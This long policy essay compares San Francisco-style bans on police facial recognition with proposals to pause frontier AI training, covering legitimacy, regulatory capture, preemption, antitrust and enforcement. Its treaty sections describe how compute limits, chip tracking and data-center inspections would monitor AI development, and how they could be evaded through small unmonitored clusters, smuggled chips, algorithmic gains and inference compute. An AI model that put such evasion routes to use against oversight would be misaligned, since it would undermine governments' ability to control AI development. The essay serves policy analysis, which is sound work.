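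Amodei's commercial interest does not make his arguments wrong, and unlike most campaigners, he can slow one of the leading companies without waiting for a law. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. But Anthropic would make that judgment itself, and it has already dropped one commitment to pause.

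## Arguments over who has the authority to impose a ban

Anthropic's managers have the authority to delay the company's own training runs. Stopping someone else requires authority over them, and opponents of a ban often argue that its advocates have none.

A decision is legitimate if people have reason to accept it even when they disagree with it. Democratic theory has several tests of legitimacy, and four are useful here. Authorization means that voters chose the deciders, or chose whoever gave them the power. Inclusion means that the people affected had a say. Competence means that the deciders understood the subject. Disinterest means that they did not stand to gain from a particular answer. Few decisions pass all four. For example, a central bank that sets interest rates does well on competence and badly on inclusion, but most people accept its decisions because an elected legislature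 gave it the power and can take it back.

Inclusion is the hardest test to apply. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, attribute much of the principle's appeal to its simplicity: anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, argues that the principle is circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who may vote. His solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. On most questions that would be nearly everyone in the world, so he also considers substitutes, such as limiting what a smaller electorate may do to outsiders or making it compensate them.

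No city council could pass this test if we took it literally, so it is more useful to ask how many of the people with a lot at stake have no vote. Defining electorates by geography works fairly well for streetlights and parking, because those decisions affect residents far more than outsiders, but it works less well when a decision has large effects far away.

### A city council's ban

Supervisor Aaron Peskin introduced San Francisco's ordinance in January 2019, according to the Tenth Amendment Center (2019), a group that campaigns against federal power. The board's first vote, on May 14, was 8 to 1 with two supervisors absent, as Piedmont Exedra's *SF Supes vote to ban facial recognition technology* (2019) reported. The final vote was 10 to 1. Catherine Stefani, who cast the only vote against it in May, said the amendments had not dealt with her concerns about public safety, according to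 VentureBeat.

The ban was part of a longer law on surveillance oversight. Departments must disclose the surveillance technology they use or plan to use and write policies for it that the board must approve, according to WNYC's *San Francisco Approves Ban On Government's Use Of Facial Recognition Technology*. A department needs approval even to apply for a grant or accept donated equipment, the Tenth Amendment Center notes. Without that rule, police who got cameras free from a federal program or a private donor would have no reason to ask the board for anything. Peskin said that, apart from facial recognition, the ordinance was "not designed to stop the use of any technologies".

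Other cities have similar laws, many modeled on a campaign that the American Civil Liberties Union began in 2016. Oakland's also has a commission of residents review each proposal before the council votes. These laws move the decision from an unelected police chief to elected politicians who have to vote in public. Supporters of San Francisco's ordinance praised it for "bringing democratic oversight to surveillance technology", according to ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban*. That description fits the approval process better than the ban, which ruled out a whole technology in advance, although the same elected board passed both and can repeal them.

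San Francisco's ban therefore does well on authorization. It also does well on disinterest, because the supervisors could gain votes from it but hardly any money, whereas a police department that approves its own tools is judging its own powers. Its record on competence is mixed, because the supervisors had to amend the law within months to allow ordinary phones.

Low turnout weakens a council's claim to speak for its city. American city elections often draw far fewer than half of eligible voters, especially when they do not coincide with state or national ones. This objection applies more to Boston, which elects its council in odd-numbered years, than to San Francisco, which elects its supervisors in November of even-numbered years, when more people vote. Still, a council elected by a minority of eligible voters has a stronger claim to speak for the city than a police chief or a software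 company does.

Cameras in San Francisco would scan many people who can't vote there, including tourists, commuters, children and immigrants without citizenship. The ban protects these people, so they have little reason to complain that nobody asked them. Crime victims are more likely to be harmed by it. Most of them live in the city and can vote, but nobody can know in advance whose attacker the software would have identified, so future victims can't organize. People who expected surveillance to harm them were able to organize, and the coalition behind the ordinance included advocates for racial justice, immigrants and the homeless. Stefani's was the only vote that reflected the concerns of future victims.

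Neighboring towns had no say in San Francisco's facial recognition ban. If someone who lives in San Francisco commits burglaries in Daly City, detectives there might want help that San Francisco's police are not allowed to give. The harm is probably small, because Daly City can buy its own software.

A later board can repeal the ban as easily as this one passed it, and San Francisco's voters already loosened the oversight rules in 2024. Campaigners who want facial recognition banned permanently will see this as a weakness, but most democratic theorists see it as closer to a strength, because people should be able to change their minds about the rules they live under. A more serious problem is that police can ignore a council's vote, as some departments have.

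### Who may ask for a pause

An open letter binds no one, so its signers need no authority to write it. They are petitioning, as the coalition in San Francisco did, and the tests of authority apply to whoever acts on the petition. A poll may show that the public agrees with a letter, but it does not authorize anyone to impose a pause.

The 2023 letter said that decisions about powerful AI must not fall to "unelected tech leaders", though it appealed first to those same leaders. Asking powerful people to stop is consistent with objecting to their power, but a pause that the laboratories arranged among themselves would have left them to decide what it covered and when it ended. The employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta who signed the July 2026 letter avoided this problem by writing to the US government, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

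Critics also questioned the motives behind the 2023 letter. Reuters reported at the time that Elon Musk's foundation was the main funder of the Future of Life Institute. A limit at GPT-4's level would have let Musk's new company, xAI, catch up with OpenAI, so he could have gained from it whatever his reasons for signing. But xAI would have had to stop at the same level, and the great majority of the signers had no AI company.

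### The charge of regulatory capture

A leading company might gain from rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist, has repeatedly accused Anthropic of attempting it. In October 2025, when Sacks was the White House's AI czar, he wrote that the company was pursuing capture through "fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, publicly rejected the charge and that Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, defended the company.

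Sacks repeated the charge when Amodei outlined his proposed law in November 2026. He wrote that risk assessments, audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses build for themselves (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Fixed costs do weigh more on small companies. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take half the revenue of a startup that earns $10 million, but less than 0.01% of Anthropic's, which had reached a rate of $65 billion a year by August.

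Whether startups would have to pay depends on the thresholds. Sacks objects that a limit of 10²⁵ operations is about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ used for leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. If a frontier run cost $1 billion, a run at the threshold would cost about $10 million at the same price per operation, which a well-funded startup could afford. The gap will widen if the limit stays fixed while companies train larger models.

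But a draft federal bill tied to Anthropic has a $500 million revenue test as well as the compute limit, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026). If the bill covers only companies that meet both thresholds, as in the framework that Anthropic gave Congress in June, a startup with little revenue is exempt however large its model. Amodei had written in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors", for example by exempting companies with low revenue or less capable models, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026).

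These exemptions mostly answer the charge about startups. But as VandeHei and Allen point out, safety advocates have long worried about small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. A law that exempts more models to protect competition leaves more of this risk unregulated.

The charge also fits Amodei's proposals for audits and resident evaluators better than his waiting period, because Anthropic has already adopted much of what it wants the law to require. The waiting period would delay only companies that train frontier models, and a startup could use the time to catch up. Karpf argues that Amodei consistently favors regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage over its competitors.

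Sacks objects more broadly to any licensing agency, which he calls "a DMV for AI" after the state offices that issue driver's licenses. He predicts that models will wait in long queues for approval while China carries on without such rules. Kahn answers that regulation does not usually destroy competition. He points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety laws, although large chains probably find compliance easier. He also notes that China's rules on labeling AI-generated content are stricter than America's. This is a weak reply to Sacks's point about China, because labeling rules do not delay a model's training or release for months.

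Critics on the left make the same charge but draw the opposite conclusion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Karpf doubts that evaluators inside a company could stay independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that evaluators who earned that much from the AI industry would depend on it, while those who earned a fifth as much would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. Bank supervisors do better, in his view, because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines.

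Karpf wrote before Amodei proposed to require evaluators by law, which Amodei now calls the only way to "ensure universal compliance". The proposal addresses the objection about force but not the one about salaries.

Both sides of this argument have a stake in the outcome. Sacks invests in technology companies, which could benefit from lighter rules, and Amodei runs one that could benefit from stricter rules. Legislators routinely hear from interested parties, so it matters more whether elected officials can hear the other side and rewrite the proposal. Congress can do this with Amodei's bill, but the public has no such power over an agreement among companies.

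### Decisions that cross borders

A city that bans facial recognition mainly governs its own police. A model trained in Texas might help a doctor in Kenya or attack a hospital there, but Kenyans can't vote in Texas. Even the US Congress represents only about 4% of the people exposed to a worldwide catastrophe. If everyone exposed to a risk should have a say in accepting it, no national legislature has a good claim to accept this one on everyone's behalf.

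The same reasoning creates a problem for a national pause. If the United States stopped training, people abroad would lose medicines or software without having had a vote on the decision. Kahn reports that the British government is already studying how much harm it would suffer without access to the best models, partly because the Trump administration briefly restricted foreign access to an Anthropic model in June. But continuing to train is also a decision, which a few companies now make, and an American law would at least add the consent of one electorate.

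Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, argues that ideally there would be no limit on who may vote, but that the logic of democracy limits what they may vote on. Abolishing elections is a natural example, since it would stop later voters from deciding anything. People who fear losing control of AI could argue that voters may not approve superintelligence either. Opponents who think a worldwide pause would need a world government could say the same of the pause.

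An international agreement would give more of the people affected a say, though only through their governments, some of which are unelected. According to VandeHei and Allen, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI.

### The fight over preemption

In the United States, the dispute over which level of government can restrict AI has become a fight over preemption, in which federal law overrides state and local laws. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local laws that restrict AI, without replacing them with federal rules. The Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal broadband funding, but on July 1 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill.

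Supporters of facial and emotion recognition bans and supporters of a frontier AI pause both opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The AI Now Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union wanted to keep state protections against discrimination and surveillance. The Future of Life Institute and Encode wanted states to be able to regulate frontier companies while Congress did nothing. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called the moratorium too blunt. Opposition extended well beyond these two camps, with forty state attorneys general from both parties also objecting.

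Republican lawmakers tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), and several more attempts followed. The table shows how the main ones would likely affect bans like San Francisco's. It is based on Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) and, for the June 2026 draft, GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

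| Attempt | What it would override | Effect on bans on police facial recognition |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | State and local laws restricting AI, for ten years | Covered on a plain reading, but open to challenge |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | "Onerous" state AI laws, through lawsuits and the loss of some broadband money | Unlikely target; the order recommends that Congress leave states' own use of AI to them |
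| Draft Great American AI Act, June 2026 | State laws on AI development, for three years | Probably none, because the bans concern use |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | New duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | None, because rules for deployers and users would stand |

The House moratorium would have been the most dangerous for facial recognition bans. It covered cities as well as states, and facial recognition software is plainly AI. But cities could have argued that by restricting their own police they were managing a department rather than regulating the AI market. The Supreme Court accepted a similar distinction in *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004), when it held that a federal law against barring "any entity" from selling telecommunications did not stop Missouri from barring its own towns. A police department could also have declined to buy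 the software. Neither option would have protected Portland's rule for private businesses, so that rule would have been the easiest to strike down.

No court has decided whether the president can override state AI laws, which the Senate refused to do. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. EPIC made the same objection to a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July 2026, which would treat laws like Colorado's AI Act as preempted wherever they conflict with federal regulation. By then Colorado had replaced its 2024 act with a weaker one, before any court ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The threat of preemption can therefore lead a state to change its law even if the legal theory behind the threat is wrong.

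Congress has the clearest authority to override the states, so the dispute over its bills is more about their contents than its authority. The June draft, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have required twice-yearly audits of the leading laboratories in exchange for the three-year freeze on state laws. Labor unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about advanced AI.

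The FRONTIER Act, from the same two sponsors, is narrower, and its division of authority fits the test of inclusion quite well. A model's developer affects people in every state, which is a good reason for one national rule. The people who live with a police department's cameras are mostly local, so the bill would leave decisions about them to states and cities. Broadband Breakfast suggests that courts might read "developer" broadly, in which case states and cities could lose that authority over a police force that adapted its own software.

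In November 2026 Trahan proposed making the bill a minimum standard, so that states could keep stricter rules. Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves the chances of this version. Someone would still have to judge which state laws are stricter. If a state halted frontier training within its borders, a safety advocate would call the law more protective than federal audits, and a company would probably answer that it was a different kind of policy.

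## How a use ban and a training pause can be enforced

A city that restricts its own police can check whether they comply by first looking at its budget, because it pays for their equipment. Anyone enforcing a pause on frontier training would first have to check the chips, which private companies own and many countries want.

### How a city enforces a ban

Under an ordinance like San Francisco's, a police department that wants a new camera system must first disclose the plan and win the council's approval in a public vote. The council can refuse, or approve the cameras on condition that face recognition stays off. This control requires few resources, and it applies before officers come to depend on the system.

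Councils have often failed to use this power. *Procurement Power* (2025), a post on the Electronic Frontier Foundation's Deeplinks blog, says that sellers hide contracts in "consent agendas", lists of routine items that a council passes together without debate. But it reports that in 2025 at least 23 American jurisdictions ended, canceled or rejected programs from Flock Safety, which makes license plate readers. Officials in Hays County and San Marcos, Texas, asked for evidence that the readers worked and received none. A council can refuse facial recognition in the same way it refuses plate readers.

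The contract makes the council's conditions binding on the seller. It can require the seller to disable face recognition, log every search, open the log to city auditors and delete the data when the contract ends. If the seller breaks these terms, the city can stop paying.

The department then has to report publicly on how it uses the system. Because the department writes this report itself, an auditor should compare it with the seller's logs. Even a good audit covers only the systems the city knows about, so it would probably miss an officer who used a personal account on someone else's app.

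Excluding evidence from an illegal search makes the search less useful to police. A city has little power to exclude evidence on its own, because state law governs most criminal trials. Police can also treat a match as a lead and build the case from other evidence. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* describes arrests of protesters in Miami, which had no ban. The arrest reports mentioned only "investigative means", and defense lawyers learned about the facial recognition from journalists. Lawyers cannot ask a judge to exclude evidence from a search they do not know about, so a rule on evidence also needs a duty to disclose searches.

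Residents' lawsuits are the only control here that city officials do not have to start. They share exclusion's weakness, which is that few people know a system has scanned them. A San Francisco department that stops within the 30 days allowed may face no court order, and few people in Boston would sue just to get a court order if the city did not have to pay a winner's legal fees.

### What control of purchases cannot reach

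A free trial involves no purchase, so a rule that applies only to spending doesn't cover it. By the time the seller asks for money, officers already rely on the product, and the council has to decide whether to take it away. Deeplinks calls this the "pilot loophole". A council can close most of this loophole by requiring approval for any new technology, paid or free, as San Francisco does for donated equipment, but it still can't stop an individual officer from trying an app.

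Private cameras are harder to regulate, because a shop can run its own facial recognition and call the police when it finds a match, without the city buying anything. Portland dealt with this by restricting businesses directly, which brought it more opponents. According to The Markup, Amazon lobbied the city for the first time, spending $12,000, and the Oregon Bankers Association wanted an exception so that banks could give the police evidence about robberies.

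Police can also get facial recognition results from other agencies. The Markup examined 17 bans in early 2021 and found six cities where officials said police could still obtain results from outside sources. Pittsburgh's ordinance exempts technology that another government body operates. Ricky Burgess, a council member who voted for the ordinance under protest, told colleagues that it "does not stop facial recognition".

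Other laws are less clear about whether police can use matches made by others. The police chief in Northampton, Massachusetts, thought officers could use matches from outside agencies and businesses. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union replied that the law forbids the city to spend any resources on facial recognition, including staff time. A city could settle such disputes by expressly forbidding police to request or use outside matches. But officers don't always know how an outside agency identified a suspect, so a ban on requesting matches is easier to enforce than a ban on using them.

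### How a training pause would work

A pause on frontier training would involve far fewer people. Only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, and each needs tens of thousands of specialized chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty that relies on both facts, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

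The first step is to track new AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three firms supply most of the fast memory. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record nearly every new chip and follow it to a data center, though China is developing its own supply chain.

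The next step is to find the chips that companies already have. Owners would have to report their large data centers, and governments could check the reports against sales records, power use and satellite images. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that smuggled chips are a particular problem because they may leave no records to follow.

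Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can check how companies use them. The draft treaty sets these limits, which its text describes as best guesses:

| Subject | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | Banned above 10²⁴ operations; needs approval above 10²² |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned above 10²³ operations |
| Chips outside monitored sites | No cluster larger than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 |
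| Register of larger clusters | Due within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, then updated at least every 90 days |
| Moving chips | 14 days' notice, and approval |
| Inspection of a suspected site | Access within 24 hours; at most 20 inspections a year in each country |
| Leaving the treaty | 12 months' notice, and removal or disabling of large clusters |

The ban on training is strict. Training a leading model now takes roughly 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit. Even DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴, or about three times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. The ban would still let people use existing models.

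The two limits on training explain the choice of 16 chips. The compute in a training run is

chips × operations per second × utilization × seconds = total training compute

Utilization is the share of a chip's maximum speed that the training actually achieves. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in a low-precision format, and Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilization. For 16 chips running for 7.3 days, or about 631,000 seconds, this gives

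16 × (1.98 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 × 631,000 ≈ 10²²

Someone with a small, unmonitored cluster could cross the lower limit in a week, but would need two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴, which makes crossing it impractical.

At the same utilization, 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours. A run that short could start and finish between monthly inspections, so the treaty requires continuous monitoring at large data centers. Before a run above 10²² operations, the developer would have to provide its code, its data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

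During the run, inspectors could use cameras, measure power consumption and repeat parts of the computation to check the developer's account. They could also limit the speed of connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were being used for, the operator would have to turn the chips off. Chips that report on their own use would make much of this unnecessary, but Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take two to five years.

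The 24-hour deadline makes the rules for inspecting a suspected secret site look stronger than they are. The treaty's Executive Council must approve an inspection, and it would at first consist of the United States and China and decide by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of itself. The other country could still rely on its satellites, its spies and informants who are offered asylum under the treaty, and it would probably treat a refusal as evidence of guilt.

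Each government would set penalties for its own companies and researchers. If a country broke the treaty, the council could call for sanctions or order the country to give up chips, though again only by consensus. As a last resort, any member could act alone, with a cyberattack or a military strike on a data center. That threat might deter a small country, but an American strike on a Chinese data center, or the reverse, could start a war between nuclear powers.

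### Why a fixed threshold weakens

A limit on compute restricts dangerous abilities only indirectly, and developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, and Barnett cites estimates ranging from 3 to 60.

A model that needs 10²⁴ operations to train today would need 10²² in a little over four years at the slower rate, or in less than 14 months at the faster rate. Sixteen unmonitored chips could then train it in a week. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite.

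A pause might slow this progress, because researchers need compute to test their ideas, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) argues. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) adds that many efficiency gains are large only at large scale. A developer limited to small runs would benefit less from them and might not discover them. The historical rates therefore probably overstate how fast algorithms would improve under a strict limit, though nobody has observed progress under one.

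Another problem is that developers can improve a finished model's answers without more training by letting it work longer on each question, which uses more compute. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes one hypothesis in which training compute and the compute used per answer substitute for each other, so that halving the first and doubling the second gives the same performance. On this hypothesis, a model just under the treaty's limit could match one trained with ten times as much compute if it used ten times as much compute for each answer. That would be expensive for a service with millions of users, but not for someone who needed only a few answers.

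*Beyond Training* (2026) reviews laws and codes that use compute thresholds, including the EU AI Act, and finds that all of them count compute used in training and none imposes duties for running a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

As algorithms improve, the treaty lets its technical body lower the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the council must agree to keep them lower. It also bans research that would make training much more efficient. The treaty is less equipped to control the running of models. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to watch much smaller clusters. A country also could not prove that it had deleted every copy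 of the model.

The draft treaty therefore depends on a halt before anyone trains a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that existing models could not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. If Amodei is right, a treaty signed now would probably have to provide for monitoring how companies run their models as well as how they train them.

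### The surveillance objection

On a panel in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Under his proposal, companies could still sell access to existing models and train narrow ones, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcement would require "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*).

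Whether Hodak is right depends on how low the limit is and how long the pause lasts. If a government banned only runs of 10²⁷ operations or more, a site with 10,000 H100s would need over three years to break the rule, so inspectors could ignore much smaller sites. The burden would fall on a few companies, and other industries already accept similar ones. American meat producers, for example, may not slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are present.

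Hodak's objection is much stronger against the draft treaty. Its ban on research would require governments to interview AI researchers, keep track of where they work and put auditors inside some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that 70,000 people attend the main conferences. They admit that without the research ban, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be morally undesirable. To enforce a long pause, governments would therefore have to monitor either researchers or a growing number of computers.

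They reply that the race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny, because perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They would also define the inspectors' powers narrowly and require transparency. This is a good reply for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who thinks it is far off would be accepting real surveillance now to prevent a distant danger.

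People who oppose facial recognition because it lets governments watch them could support data center inspections without contradicting themselves, since inspectors would be checking machines. They would find it harder to support the monitoring of researchers.

### Competition between the United States and China

Even a perfectly enforced American pause would not stop Chinese companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest one might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but no others were required to, the next competitor might catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want a global treaty.

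Such a treaty makes cheating more tempting. A secret project gains a country only a small advantage while everyone is racing, but could put it far ahead if everyone else has stopped. Both governments also have military data centers that they would not want a rival to enter. The treaty allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, which makes it easier to sign but leaves each side less sure that the other is complying. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

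Scher and colleagues argue that a country would gain no advantage by secretly building superintelligence, because doing so would destroy that country along with its rivals. If rival governments believed this, they would not want to cheat on a treaty, and inspections would mainly reassure them. But a government that thought it could control superintelligence would still have a strong reason to build it. The treaty therefore depends as much on what leaders believe about the danger as on how well inspectors can count chips.

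### The antitrust problem

Competition law makes it hard for American companies to agree among themselves to pause training. Competitors generally may not agree to limit what they offer customers, and a promise to improve their products more slowly looks much like such an agreement.

On September 18, 2026, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the complaint dates most of the coordination to September 12, when Amodei published the first essay on pacing and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with it. Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made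 illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the complaint also cites the July statement by AI company employees as an earlier sign of coordination.

The subscribers accept that each company may slow its own work, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or for an exemption from competition law. But they object to replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warns that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies govern its safety.

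On the public facts, the claim looks weak. Four executives who praise the same idea have not necessarily agreed to do anything, and the essay set no common speed. Amodei wanted the companies to agree on actual limits on progress, and such a pact would be much easier to attack. He foresaw this and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for safety discussions. Altman replied that companies need not wait for one. If Altman is wrong, the lawsuit could discourage the leading companies from working out the details of a slowdown, even if they win the case.

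A law would mostly avoid the problem, since companies that obey the same statute have not conspired. The suit therefore strengthens the case for asking Congress, rather than the labs, to impose a pause. Cities do not face this problem with use bans, because any customer may refuse to buy a product.

### Many small users or a few large ones

A city enforcing a facial recognition ban has to control thousands of officers, any of whom could break it in a minute at almost no cost. An officer who does so gains little, perhaps a lead in one case, and the city often won't find out. A company would need a large data center, months of work and the silence of many employees to break a training pause, so outsiders would be much more likely to notice.

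But the company would also have far more to gain, especially while its rivals obeyed. Fines that deter most businesses might not deter it. The EU AI Act's maximum fine of 7% of annual turnover would be about $4.6 billion for Anthropic at its August 2026 rate of revenue, and a company that expected to dominate the market might willingly pay that. Inspectors would need the power to stop a training run or take away the chips.

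The two rules also differ in how much cheating they can tolerate. If police obey a facial recognition ban nine times out of ten, it still prevents most of the searches. A pause meant to give governments a few extra months can also work despite a small violation, but one meant to prevent superintelligence might fail the first time anyone succeeds in breaking it.

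## Case reports of police and companies under facial recognition restrictions

Most of what is known about how police behave under a ban comes from journalists, lawsuits and public records requests. These sources are useful for finding breaches, but they rarely show how many searches a ban prevented, because an officer who decides not to run a search leaves no record of that decision.

### Searches through other police forces

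Officers in San Francisco and Austin repeatedly asked police in neighboring towns to run facial recognition searches on suspects' photographs, as MacMillan (2024) revealed in the *Washington Post* that May. San Francisco's police had made at least five such requests since the city's 2019 ban. The Daly City police ran some of the searches, and an intelligence center shared by federal, state and local agencies ran others. None found a match, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*.

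Austin police made at least 13 requests for facial recognition searches to police in Leander, a suburb half an hour's drive away, and some led to arrests. David Wilson, a Leander officer, had access to Clearview AI, which searches for faces in photographs from the public internet. Clearview forbids its police customers to share their accounts, but Wilson ran the searches himself and usually emailed the results. Austin's rule covers "information obtained" from facial recognition as well as the software, with some exceptions, so asking another department to run the searches did not clearly avoid the rule. The city said it had not known about the searches and was investigating.

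San Francisco's police admitted to six breaches and blamed most of them on two officers, as Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* reported. The city's amended ordinance can be read as allowing matches from another force's system, but given this admission, the department evidently did not read it that way.

The nonprofit Secure Justice sued the city in July 2024. Brian Hofer, who runs the group, helped draft the ordinance. The suit alleges that the police broke the ban more often than they admit and left several breaches out of their annual reports, according to KALW (2024). It also alleges that the department failed for four years to submit 42 policies on how it uses surveillance equipment. Hofer says the police ignored every notice he sent them before suing.

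The case was still undecided in autumn 2025, according to The Voice of San Francisco. In an earlier suit, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union accused the police of breaking the same ordinance by watching the 2020 George Floyd protests through a business district's cameras. The court dismissed the suit, and the two groups lost again on appeal. That suit did not concern facial recognition, but it relied on the same right to sue.

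To discourage such suits, Supervisor Matt Dorsey and two colleagues introduced a bill in September 2025 to stop courts from awarding legal fees to people who win them. Dorsey called the suits a "legislate-and-litigate" shakedown by the advocates who had written the law. 48 Hills countered in *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025) that surveillance cases are a tiny part of the $70 million the city has paid since 2010 to settle suits against its police. Most of those suits involved deaths, violence or wrongful arrests.

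The city's own auditors proposed a different change that October. *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (City and County of San Francisco, 2025) recommends matching the level of oversight to each technology's risk. Bultman (2026) reported in *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* that by July 2026 the board was due to consider a large bill with a provision to reduce oversight.

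Elsewhere, police may openly use other agencies' results. In Easthampton, Massachusetts, a police spokesman told The Markup that officers could use matches from another force as evidence, but not from businesses. An aide to the councilor who wrote Boston's ban confirmed that police there might also have access through other agencies. Neither described an actual search.

The known breaches are few compared with the searches police run without a ban. Los Angeles officers ran nearly 30,000 searches in about eleven years, or roughly 2,700 a year. San Francisco has a little over a fifth as many people, so at the same rate its police would have run about 600 a year, or 3,000 between the ban and the *Post*'s investigation. Even if San Francisco's officers hid 50 searches for every one the *Post* found, the total would be about 250. The comparison is rough, since San Francisco's police might never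 have used the software as heavily, but it suggests that the ban prevented many more searches than officers outsourced.

### New Orleans

New Orleans replaced its ban on facial recognition with a permit system, and its police have broken the new rules. The city council passed the ban in December 2020, shortly after The Lens, a local news site, revealed that the police had been using the technology through other agencies despite years of denials.

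Homicides then rose from about 120 in 2019 to more than 200 in 2021. Mayor LaToya Cantrell asked the council to reverse the ban, and in July 2022 it did, by 4 votes to 2. The new ordinance let detectives request searches in investigations of violent crime and required reports to the council, but did not allow them to use facial recognition as a "surveillance tool".

In the first nine months, the police used their new power 13 times and made no arrests as a result. Politico later reported on 15 completed searches up to August 2023. Nine found no match, and three of the six matches were wrong. There were too few searches to measure how well the software works, but they achieved little given that supporters had justified the reversal by citing the murder rate.

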